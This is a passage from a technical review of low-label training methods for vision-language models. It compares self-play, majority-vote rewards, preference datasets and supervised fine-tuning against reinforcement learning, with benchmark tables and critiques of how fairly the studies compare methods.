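He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, started from images alone. Two copies of one model take turns in training. The questioner writes questions about an image, and the reasoner answers each one several times. If $c$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the questioner's reward is

$$r = 1 - |2c - 1|$$

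minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0.2 when 90% do, so the questioner learns to write questions that the reasoner finds hard. The reasoner then trains with GRPO on questions for which $c$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, with the majority answer as the label.

This range keeps the questions with the most varied rewards, which GRPO needs, but these are also the questions on which the vote is least certain. Another model estimated that 72% of the majority labels were correct in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third.

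Qwen2.5-VL-3B's published average across seven tests rose from 30.6% to 47.3% over three rounds, about the same as after GRPO on human-labeled data (47.1%). Much of the gain came from HallusionBench, a test with yes-or-no questions, where the model's score jumped from 32.8% to 91.8% in the first round. A starting score so far below chance suggests that many answers were in the wrong format, as in the satellite experiment. The averages in the table are calculated from the individual scores on the other six tests.

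| Model | Start | Untrained questioner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GRPO with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.8 | 35.2 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 47.5 | – |

The 3B model improved in every round and nearly matched the result with human labels. The 7B model got worse in the second round, recovered in the third, and finished five points below the result with human labels. For this model, questions from an untrained questioner worked nearly as well as three rounds of joint training.

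Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B hardly gained. VisPlay reports that its average rose from 43.6% to 45.7%, but these figures do not match the individual scores. The plain average of all seven tests fell from 52.4% to 51.3%, because the model's HallusionBench score dropped by almost 13 points. The method seems to help weaker models most. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the falling quality of the labels would eventually reverse the gains.

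### A frozen judge beside the vote

Wu, Shi and colleagues argue that majority voting discards useful information because it counts a 5–3 vote the same as a unanimous one and leaves out the reasoning behind the answers. Training on votes also narrowed the range of answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 57% of problems at least once in ten attempts, averaged over two tests. This fell to 48% after training on votes, compared with 53% after GRPO with true answers.

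Voting also failed on two of the other models tested. On MathVision, a test of competition problems with diagrams, the weak Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 12.8% to 9.6%, as one would expect from voting among mostly wrong answers. But the much stronger Qwen3-VL-8B also fell, from 53.0% to 51.7%, so competence alone doesn't guarantee that voting will help.

Their remedy adds a judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. It gives each attempt a score $s$ from 0 to 1 for its answer, its reasoning and its use of the image. The reward for an attempt with answer $a$ is

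$$R = \hat p(a)\, g(s), \qquad g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

where $\hat p(a)$ is the share of the eight attempts that gave the same answer. A separate penalty applies to attempts in the wrong format. The team also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward stays small. In a 5–3 split, ordinary GRPO with majority votes would put the advantages of the two answers about 2.1 apart, while here the gap is only about 0.25.

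With these settings, $g$ runs only from about 0.94 to 1.03. If five attempts give a wrong answer that the judge scores 0, and three give the right answer with a score of 1, the wrong answer earns a reward of 0.59 and the right answer 0.39. The judge can therefore break a tie between answers but cannot overturn a clear majority. It can also favor better reasoning among attempts that reach the same answer, which a vote alone cannot do.

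The judge still improved the scores. Averaged over two tests, the untrained model scored 22.7%. Rewarding the share of agreement alone raised this to 22.9%, majority voting to 24.5%, and multiplying the share by the judge's factor to 26.9%. The full method reached 27.6%.

On the five tests in the earlier comparison, the full method gained 2.4 to 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 for majority voting and about 3 for training on true answers. It took 1.4 times as long to train as either. The model still solved only 54% of problems at least once in ten attempts, so the method had reduced the narrowing but not eliminated it.

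The paper also describes a failure that the formula makes likely, in which training reinforces a wrong answer because most attempts agree on it and the judge scores it highly. A judge that is a frozen copy of the same model is prone to the same errors, and it doesn't improve as the model in training does.

### Which labels remain

All the starting models had already been through instruction tuning. The table lists the other sources of supervision that each method used.

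| Method | Images and requests | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SeVa | From LLaVA's instruction data | The assumption that the clear image gives the better answer |
| SIMA | From LLaVA's instruction data | The model itself, shown the reference answer |
| RLAIF-V | From existing datasets | An open VLM, which may be the model itself, and a language model that splits the answers |
| MM-UPT | Existing mathematics problems, or the model's own questions about their images | Majority votes |
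| VisPlay | 47,000 collected images, questions by the model | Majority votes |
| *When Models Judge Themselves* | Existing mathematics problems | Shares of agreement and a frozen copy of the model |

Choosing the problems is a form of supervision. MM-UPT improved the model on moderately difficult problems and made it worse on hard ones. Someone with a new collection of unlabeled images would have to check some answers to know which kind they had. VisPlay's images include charts, exams and textbook pages that people had already collected to train models to reason.

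Test labels can also influence the choice of settings. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of the small added matrices that SeVa trains, and MM-Vet scores ranged from 32.8 to 37.2. The headline result uses the highest-scoring size, which gained 6.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the smallest size.

Methods that reward agreement need labels to decide when to stop, because the reward can keep rising while accuracy collapses. A small validation set is enough to catch the worst failures. With 100 labeled questions, an accuracy of 44% has a standard error of about five points, so a fall to 2.4% would be obvious, but the set would be too small to distinguish a one-point gain from voting from a three-point gain.

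## Comparing preference datasets and methods on the same model

Before any preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a false object in 54.5% of its image descriptions in the RLAIF-V team's tests, 50.8% in the SIMA team's, and 46.3% in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026). The model is the same, so the eight-point spread must come from the testing, and it is larger than the differences between many alignment methods.

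According to *Beyond Seeing* (2026), a team should check the image subset, the prompts, the generation settings, the program that reads the answers and the version of the judge before comparing its results with published ones. The judge version can be impossible to match, because in June 2024 OpenAI retired one GPT-4 version that earlier papers may have used.

Differences between base models make results even harder to compare. RLHF-V mentioned a false object in 12.2% of its descriptions, and LLaVA-1.6-7B after DPO did so in 14.0%. But RLHF-V's starting model had a rate of 50.5%, while LLaVA-1.6-7B started at 14.1%, so DPO barely lowered its rate. Sarker and colleagues print both results in one table, though they mark RLHF-V's as copied from its paper and not directly comparable. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) also retests its main competitors with the same settings and judge, and lists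 other published scores only for reference.

### Three datasets, one model

In July 2024, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple tried to separate these factors in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* by aligning a single model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, and changing one part of the training at a time. They first ran DPO on three public datasets, using all the pairs in each and then a random 5,000. VLFeedback contains model answers ranked by GPT-4V, POVID contains good answers to which GPT-4V added errors, and RLHF-V contains human corrections.

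| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal grade, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
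| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |

Object recall is coverage measured on Object HalBench's photographs. The MMHal column uses a revised version of MMHal-Bench that shows the image to the judge, GPT-4o. The original judge receives only text, and the team disagreed with it in 21 of 96 cases. In one, the model correctly described four people as a man, a woman and two children, and the judge marked this as a hallucination because its reference answer gave only the number. The team also checked 100 answers that POPE counted as wrong and found that the official answer was wrong or disputable in about 20 of them.

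No dataset is best on every test. VLFeedback's large gain on LLaVA-Bench came mostly from its size, since 5,000 pairs added only two points. The model trained on RLHF-V got the best MMHal grades but the lowest recall and LLaVA-Bench scores, so it was more accurate partly because it described less.

The two RLHF-V rows also give an idea of the noise. The smaller set contains seven eighths of the larger one, yet the MM-Vet scores differ by 2.6 points. The untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score is 80.9 in one of the paper's tables and 79.0 in another. Differences of two or three points on these tests could easily be due to chance. The team also searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$, and reported the best result for each method. The full DPO grid has 432 combinations, so the best score could be high partly by chance.

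Later work supports the warning about size. Qiu and colleagues trained on VLFeedback and on LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human rankings and concluded that overfitting is common in multimodal preference data. On both datasets, reducing the influence of easy pairs worked better than plain DPO on most tests.

### Which part of a pair matters

To vary the answers, Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 VLFeedback examples and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one in which GPT-4 had inserted plausible errors. The MMHal grade rose from 3.00 to 3.33 and the LLaVA-Bench score from 83.1 to 86.7, but the MM-Vet score fell from 43.2 to 38.0. Errors that a reader could spot without seeing the image worked less well.

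They then varied the source of the chosen answers. The model scored 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench with GPT-4V's answers and 88.6 with answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one in training. The MMHal grades were almost identical. The team saw no benefit in learning from GPT-4V. Given the noise, the result is best read as a tie. GPT-4V had also ranked the LLaVA-1.5 answers first among several, so the data still reflected its judgment. Nam and Jeong later found a larger effect in the same direction, with a model's own answers working much better than those of stronger models.

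### Offline and online training

All of these runs were offline, meaning the pairs existed before training began. In online DPO, the model writes two new answers at each step and a judge, here LLaVA-1.6-34B, picks the better one. The team also tried mixing the two approaches by choosing at random between an old pair and a new one.

On POVID's images and requests, offline training gave higher recall than online training (73.5 against 68.5) but a lower LLaVA-Bench score (78.6 against 82.6). The mixture kept both advantages, with a recall of 74.5 and a LLaVA-Bench score of 82.8.

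The RLHF-V result is more interesting for anyone with few labels, because online training used the dataset's images and requests but not its human corrections. It reached about the same MMHal grade as offline training, 3.27 against 3.26. Offline training lowered recall to 64.3 and LLaVA-Bench to 70.6, whereas online training left them about where they started, at 68.1 and 79.7. So for a model that had not written the original answers, a larger model's judgments of new answers were more useful than the 5,700 human corrections of old ones. *OViP* (2025) later found a more general advantage. Online training beat offline training by at least four points on the paper's index of hallucination reduction, both with DPO and with the paper's own loss, and made answers more informative.

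Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model did not reliably beat DPO in the 2024 study. With a reward model trained on POVID, the VLM's answers collapsed. Tests of the reward models suggest why. One trained on POVID preferred the chosen answer in only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, and one trained on RLHF-V did so in only 12% of POVID pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward models had probably learned to recognize edited text, since the edited answer is always the rejected one in POVID and always the chosen one in RLHF-V. The poor transfer that Li and colleagues measured a year later was less extreme, but it also came from clues in the wording.

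### Bias-driven hallucination sampling

Amirloo and colleagues also proposed a way to make rejected answers without annotators or a stronger model. Bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS) starts from a good answer in existing instruction data and cuts each sentence $y_k$ at a random point into a beginning $a_k$ and an end. The model in training then writes a new end $\tilde b_k$ while most of the image is hidden from it:

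$$\tilde b_k \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \tilde x,\; y_{<k},\; a_k)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the request with the masked image, and $y_{<k}$ denotes the original sentences before sentence $k$, so an error in one sentence does not spread to the next. In the main setting, each visual token has a 1% chance of staying visible, so the model has to guess what is usual. For a photograph of a sign reading "Telegraph Hill" and "Greenwich Road", it generated "Broadway" and "Spring Street".

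A small sentence-comparison model then checks whether the new answer differs enough from the old one. If not, BDHS generates another, up to five attempts in total, and the last attempt does not use the original text as a guide. The team also tried adding noise to the image instead of hiding tokens, but the model's answers then often just described the picture as blurry.

The test of BDHS is the cleanest in the study because it kept POVID's 5,000 images, requests and chosen answers and replaced only the rejected ones. The offline version made the model more informative, with LLaVA-Bench rising from 81.9 to 86.3 and recall from 71.8 to 75.6. But the MMHal grade fell from 2.93 to 2.71, slightly below the untrained model's. Generating new rejected answers during training raised the MMHal grade to 2.99 and kept most of the other gains.

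BDHS still relies on existing labels, since the good answers come from data that LLaVA-1.6 had already been trained on. Its gains on yes-or-no questions also do not seem typical of the approach. BDHS raised the POPE score from 86.4 to 88.8, but a related method, in which the model injects the errors itself, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score even though it improved the model's descriptions.

### Measuring whether a model says less

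To catch models that hallucinate less only by saying less, Long and colleagues combine accuracy and coverage in one number. If $h$ is the share of object mentions that are false and $c$ is coverage, then

$$\text{Caption Score} = \frac{2\,(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

The table compares methods of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before this training, the model has $h = 4.9\%$ and $c = 64.0\%$ on AMBER, which gives a combined score of 76.5%. The DPO variants used pairs of the model's own answers judged by a larger Qwen model, and the reinforcement learning methods used the team's 800,000 object labels. The last column is accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

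| Training | Caption Score | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 61.1 | 83.1 |
| SCAPO, the team's method | 82.8 | 87.4 |

Only DPO and SCAPO improved the Caption Score, but DPO lost 12 points on the yes-or-no questions. OPA-DPO's low score is consistent with its earlier loss of coverage on LLaVA-1.5.

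SCAPO gives a segment of an answer a reward of −1 if it names any absent object, +1 if it names at least one present object for the first time, 0 if it only repeats objects, and −0.1 if it names no object on the list. Each segment's reward applies only to its own tokens. Rewarding whole answers for their Caption Score instead increased coverage, but it also raised the share of false mentions to 17%.

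The number of labels per image also mattered. With the sparser object labels that come with the photographs, SCAPO raised AMBER coverage only to 66.1%, versus 73.2% with the team's own labels. This changes the 2024 conclusion, since reinforcement learning can beat DPO, but here it needed a very dense set of labels. The yes-or-no result also needs correcting, because SCAPO's model described each image before answering, and that step alone raised the untrained model's score from 83.9% to 86.9%.

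At the untrained model's values, one more point of coverage raises the Caption Score as much as reducing false mentions by about 2.2 points, so the score favors coverage. Someone who needs every statement to be true should look at $h$ separately.

The formula also changes the ranking in the comparison by Sarker and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with several methods on the same 2,000 RLHF-V examples. DPO lowered false mentions from 8.3% to 6.3%, and CHiP lowered them to 3.9%. But coverage fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with DPO and 55.4% with CHiP, so the Caption Score calculated from these figures drops from 73.3 to 71.0 for DPO and 70.3 for CHiP. Their own method, INFUSE, reaches 80.0, with 3.1% false mentions and 68.1% coverage.

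INFUSE first trains the model to represent an image much as it represents masked copies of it, and to keep its answers close to the corrected ones. In the second stage, it matches images to the corrected answers and fine-tunes the model on those answers in the ordinary way. After the first stage, false mentions were still at 6.8% and coverage was at 60.2%, so most of the improvement came in the second. The team gives no scores for fine-tuning alone on the 2,000 answers, and this fine-tuning might explain part of the gain.

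### Matching style and length

Judges can also reward how an answer sounds. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted cautious phrases in LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers before and after DPO on pairs labeled by a language model. On three hallucination tests, "appears to be" and its variants became 2.1 times as frequent, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as frequent. More hedging does not necessarily mean that the model perceives images more accurately.

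Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, tried to remove such clues from the pairs themselves. They used 30,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as the chosen answers. To create the rejected ones, they had GPT-4o, which saw only the text, change the part of each answer that responds to the question. For example, it changed "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image". Separate prompts covered ten kinds of task, and for colors, counts and captions, a list of recently used changes kept GPT-4o from repeating itself. In a check of 500 pairs, people judged 97% of the rejected answers to be wrong in the intended way.

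On average, the chosen and rejected answers in a VaPR pair differ by six word edits and by three tokens in length, compared with 30 and 16 in POVID and 62 and 15 in RLAIF-V. Length may still be a weak clue to which answer was rejected, because the rejected answer is longer in 79% of VaPR pairs, though usually by only about a token.

During training on POVID, the model soon ranked every pair correctly, which suggests that it had found an easy clue. On VaPR, its accuracy rose more slowly and never reached 100%. On pairs made by SIMA's method, accuracy stayed near 50%, and about a fifth of those pairs consisted of two identical answers.

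Wadhawan and colleagues then trained the same models on 10,000 VaPR pairs, 10,000 SIMA-style pairs for the same requests, and POVID's 17,000 pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score over ten tests rose 1.7 points with VaPR, 0.2 with the SIMA-style pairs and 0.4 with POVID. Qwen2-VL-7B's average rose 0.8 points with VaPR and fell slightly with the other two.

Matched pairs seem to work better, but more than four fifths of LLaVA's gain with VaPR came from the three tests that GPT-4 grades. The average gain on the other seven was 0.4 points. None of the ten tests measures coverage.

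The newer model needed more data to improve. With 3,000 VaPR pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score rose by 0.8 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's did not change. With all 30,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 2.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 0.6. Fine-tuning on only the 30,000 chosen answers made both models worse, so the benefit came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

An open model, Qwen3-32B, can replace GPT-4o as the editor. Wadhawan and colleagues report that models trained on its edits reach 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's edits. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B already reaches 96% before this training, and Qwen3-32B's edits improved it about 70% as much as GPT-4o's did.

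### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of small preference datasets would start every method from the same checkpoint and use the same images and requests, so that only the answers and labels differ. It would also spend the same amount on labels for each dataset, because datasets of the same size can differ greatly in cost. VaPR's data cost about $300 to generate, or one cent per pair. At that rate, 5,000 pairs cost $50, which would buy about 170 human rankings at LLaVA-RLHF's rate of $0.30 each.

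Each method should be run on several random subsets, because the choice of subset can change scores by two points or more. The comparison should also include a simpler baseline, either training on random pairs or SFT on the preferred answers. Random pairs matter here for the same reason as in instruction selection. The tests should measure both accuracy and informativeness.

| Study | Same base model | Same images and requests | Equal labels | Several random subsets | Random or SFT baseline | Informativeness |
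|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amirloo and colleagues | Yes | In some tests, such as BDHS | Equal numbers, not costs | No | No | Object recall |
| Wadhawan and colleagues | Yes | VaPR and SIMA only | Equal numbers for VaPR and SIMA | No | SFT | Only through GPT-4's grades |
| Long and colleagues | Yes | Among reinforcement learning methods | Among reinforcement learning methods | No | No | Coverage and number of facts |
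| Sarker and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the retested part | Yes, in the retested part | No | No | Coverage |

All four studies use a common base model, but none repeats its training on several random subsets. Wadhawan and colleagues test for statistical significance by resampling the test questions, which cannot measure how much the result depends on the training pairs.

Repeating the training would take little compute. One INFUSE run takes 6.2 GPU-hours, so training on five subsets would take 31. Grading can cost more than the data. Wadhawan and colleagues spent about $800 on judge models and $300 on generating their pairs. AMBER needs no judge model, so it is a cheap first test for repeated runs.

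## Comparing supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same data

Anyone with a small set of labels has to choose whether to train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or to reward the model's own (reinforcement learning). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that in its experiments, what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new rules and new images, while what they learned through SFT did not. Many later papers repeat this conclusion, but studies with other models and data have since found that SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning, especially when labels are few.

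### The claim that SFT memorizes

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards, as text or an image, and must combine their numbers into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. The rule test changes their values to 11, 12 and 13 and includes the new rule in the prompt. For the visual test, the model is trained on black cards and tested on red ones.

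In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city, using either street photographs or descriptions of them. It learns to answer with compass directions, but in the rule test it must use "left" and "right" instead. In the visual test, a model trained on New York routes must navigate nine cities around the world.

The team first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO, using the same amount of computing for each. The table gives scores in percent. For new navigation rules, the scores count correct individual steps.

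| Change at test time | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In all six cases, reinforcement learning helped and SFT hurt, but the size of the effects varies. The new cities provide only 18 routes, so in the last row the model completed 3 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning there is too large to be chance, but the one-route loss from SFT could be. With new direction words and images, the model got 45% of steps right after reinforcement learning but completed at most 1% of routes.

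The set-up also favored reinforcement learning in some ways. In the card game, the model had up to five attempts, with feedback from a checking program after each. Reinforcement learning trained the model on this process, while the SFT examples showed one perfect answer and no feedback. In the text version, reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts but by only 0.5 points with one. The reward also penalized misreading the cards, which may be one reason the model's card recognition improved.

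Chu and colleagues did not recommend skipping SFT. Without it, reinforcement learning failed in every run on the text card game because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the program could not score. Too much SFT also caused problems, because reinforcement learning could not restore the performance that a badly overfitted checkpoint had lost. The card game had about 800,000 demonstrations, so this was not a test of small datasets.

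### Where SFT needed fewer examples

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on four Qwen models, using much smaller sets of examples. The problems came from 13 existing datasets and included diagrams, charts and science questions. In the main experiment, SFT used about 50,000 examples with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning used about 30,000 problems from the same source. The table gives the average accuracy of the weakest and strongest models on four visual mathematics tests.

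| Training | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 48.9 |
| SFT | 33.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 54.2 |
| DAPO | 31.0 | 56.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 34.7 | 55.2 |
| SFT, then DAPO | 38.0 | 55.9 |

SFT did better on the weak model, and both kinds of reinforcement learning did better on the strong one, though GRPO led by only 0.6 points. On the two models in between, SFT beat GRPO by about two points. A separate language model extracted the untrained models' answers from their text, so the formatting problem in the satellite study probably doesn't affect these baselines.

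Yu and colleagues trained on random subsets of different sizes. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, SFT beat GRPO on every model they tested, and SFT on 2,000 examples gave about the same accuracy as GRPO on 20,000 problems. With 10,000 to 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving, while SFT leveled off or got slightly worse.

They attribute the difference between models to weak models rarely producing correct answers, which leaves GRPO with little contrast to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 10% of its groups of ten answers will contain a correct one. If it solves the problem 30% of the time, about 97% of groups will contain both right and wrong answers. An SFT example shows the model a correct answer whether or not the model could have found it.

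The DAPO results partly support this. DAPO discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong and samples others in their place, so it should help if these empty groups are the main problem. It raised the strong model's average 1.8 points above GRPO's but did not help the weak model. However, DAPO can only concentrate on problems that the model sometimes solves. After SFT increased the number of such problems, DAPO raised the weak model from 33.0% to 38.0%, the largest gain in the table from reinforcement learning after SFT.

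### Rising reward and falling accuracy

During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems improved, leveled off, and then fell. Yu and colleagues saw this with both 5,000 and 10,000 training problems. They call the rewards deceptive and say the model exploited them.

Ordinary overfitting would look the same. In these runs, 90% of the reward depended on matching the known answer and 10% on the format, so a rising reward mostly meant more correct answers to the training problems. Each run lasted 200 steps regardless of dataset size. If the stated batch size of 512 refers to problems, the model went through a set of 5,000 about 20 times and a set of 1,000 about 100 times, so it could have memorized many answers. Training on majority votes is different because it can reward wrong answers.

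Part of GRPO's disadvantage on small sets may also come from repeating the data more often than SFT, which went through the same sets only ten times. Stopping GRPO earlier might have given a better result, but choosing when to stop would have required validation problems.

Starting with SFT reduced the overfitting. Models trained with SFT before GRPO ended with lower rewards on the training problems than those trained with GRPO alone, but generally did better on the tests.

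### What one SFT example contains

The claim that 2,000 examples can replace 20,000 compares different kinds of label. A GRPO example is a problem and its final answer, while an SFT example also includes a full solution written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B or the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Solutions were kept only if they reached the correct answer, so each SFT example needed the same final answer as a GRPO example, plus a stronger model's reasoning.

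If a solution has 300 tokens and a bare answer has three, then 2,000 solutions contain 600,000 tokens to imitate, while 20,000 answers contain 60,000. By this count, the solutions provide ten times as much supervision. The count is crude, since many tokens in a solution are predictable and GRPO uses each answer to score many attempts, but it shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of how much supervision a dataset provides.

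SFT also let the weakest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, imitate a much better one. Qwen2-VL-2B averaged 30.3% before training, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of its two teachers, averaged 48.9%. The strongest student was the same model as one of its teachers, so it had less to gain from imitation. This difference could explain the pattern across models just as well as the lack of contrast in GRPO does.

SFT does not need a teacher if the model is trained on its own correct answers, which requires the same labels as GRPO. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 6,400 visual problems. It also tested SFT on solutions by a large teacher, GLM-4.5, first for all the problems and then only for those of medium difficulty, which the student solved in some but not all of eight attempts. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

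| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions, medium difficulty only | 50.1 | 55.3 |

With the same labels, SFT and GRPO scored almost the same. Using the teacher's solutions instead of the model's own added about a point, and choosing the problems by difficulty added another point and a half. So the data mattered at least as much as the training method here. GRPO would be simpler for someone who has answers but no stronger model, while someone with a good teacher could expect slightly better results from SFT.

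A few demonstrations can also supplement a large set of problems that come with answers only. In a text-only experiment, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) trained a small mathematics model on 128 randomly selected demonstrations and about 46,000 such problems. Its method, FEST, trains the model toward each demonstration and away from the model's own attempts at the same problem, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns to prefer the demonstration.

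Average accuracy on six tests was 39.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 42.4% with FEST, using 128 randomly chosen demonstrations. Two other random sets of 128 gave 41.3% and 41.2%, so about half of the best gain may depend on the choice of demonstrations. SFT on the 128 demonstrations alone was not competitive. The figure of 128 again counts only the most expensive labels, and FEST also used the answers to tens of thousands of other problems.

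### DPO and what the model sees

These comparisons all used problems with a definite answer. With preference pairs, the corresponding comparison is between DPO and SFT on the chosen answers. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on models built from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 image encoders. The paper counts DPO as reinforcement learning, although DPO trains the model on fixed pairs rather than on new answers it writes.

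Each model first learned from 3.2 million instruction examples. One copy was then trained with SFT on 20,000 chosen answers, and another with DPO on the same answers and their rejected counterparts. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, DPO averaged 63.9% on 16 tests and SFT 62.3%. DPO led by 3.3 points on reading text and charts and 2.2 points on tests that depend heavily on vision, but by only 0.1 on tests of knowledge.

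With a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, DPO on 3,000 pairs scored 60.4% and SFT on 40,000 examples scored 59.5%. This seems to reverse the earlier result, in which SFT needed less data, but tripling the SFT data from 20,000 to 60,000 examples raised this model's score only from 59.4% to 59.6%. DPO also had twice as many answers per example, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a more equal test would let SFT learn from the rejected answers too.

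The data also suited DPO, since it was designed for preference training. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs whose chosen answer had fewer than 30 words. DPO's lead shrank from 1.9 to 0.8 points on the smaller model and from 1.7 to 0.5 on the larger one, mostly because DPO scores fell rather than because SFT scores rose. They suspect that short pairs offer less contrast between the two answers.

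DPO's advantage over SFT depended on the hallucination test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% of HallusionBench questions correctly after DPO and 40.8% after SFT, but its F1 scores on POPE were almost identical, at 86.6 after DPO and 86.5 after SFT.

To find out whether training had changed the image encoder, Song and colleagues detached it from the language model, froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output. A more accurate classifier means that the encoder's vectors separate the classes more clearly. In one pair of models, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after SFT. DPO also scored about a point higher on a similar test of identifying which object each patch of an image belongs to.

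The gradients offer a possible reason. When the team mapped which parts of an image sent the strongest training signal to the encoder, DPO's signal was concentrated on the regions relevant to the question, while SFT's was more scattered. If the chosen answer says that a stroller is empty and the rejected one says there is a baby in it, the difference between them depends on a small part of the picture. An SFT answer contains many words that have little to do with any particular region.

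The trained encoders also improved new models. Song and colleagues froze a trained encoder, attached it to a fresh language model and trained the rest. The average score was 52.4% with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6% with one trained on the instruction examples and with SFT, and 55.6% with one trained on the instruction examples and with DPO. Training without preferences therefore achieved more than two thirds of the improvement.

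Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or SFT, using software designed to draw boxes around objects. GRPO scored 65.9% on the 16 tests and SFT scored 62.8%. The encoder trained with GRPO also scored about two points higher on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't include the model's scores before this training, so these gaps may exist because GRPO improved the model's vision or because SFT damaged it.

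These effects require an encoder that training can change, unlike the frozen one in LLaVA's original training.

### What lets SFT transfer

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) returned to the card game in a text-only study, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They suspected that SFT models fail under new rules because the rule never changes during training. If every prompt says that face cards count as 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still reproduce every answer.

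They tested this with a deliberately inconsistent game. The prompt assigned new values to the face cards, but the program scored the formulas by the old values. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on formulas alone succeeded 68% of the time, close to its 71% in the ordinary game. When the program scored by the new values instead, the model always failed. The model could still play the game, but it did not use the stated rule.

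The team then made two changes to the SFT data, varying the card values from prompt to prompt and adding written reasoning to the answers. The table shows the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B in percent. "Large numbers" means that at least one card has a value from 14 to 19, and "five cards" means that the formula must use five numbers instead of four.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Large numbers | Five cards |
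|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
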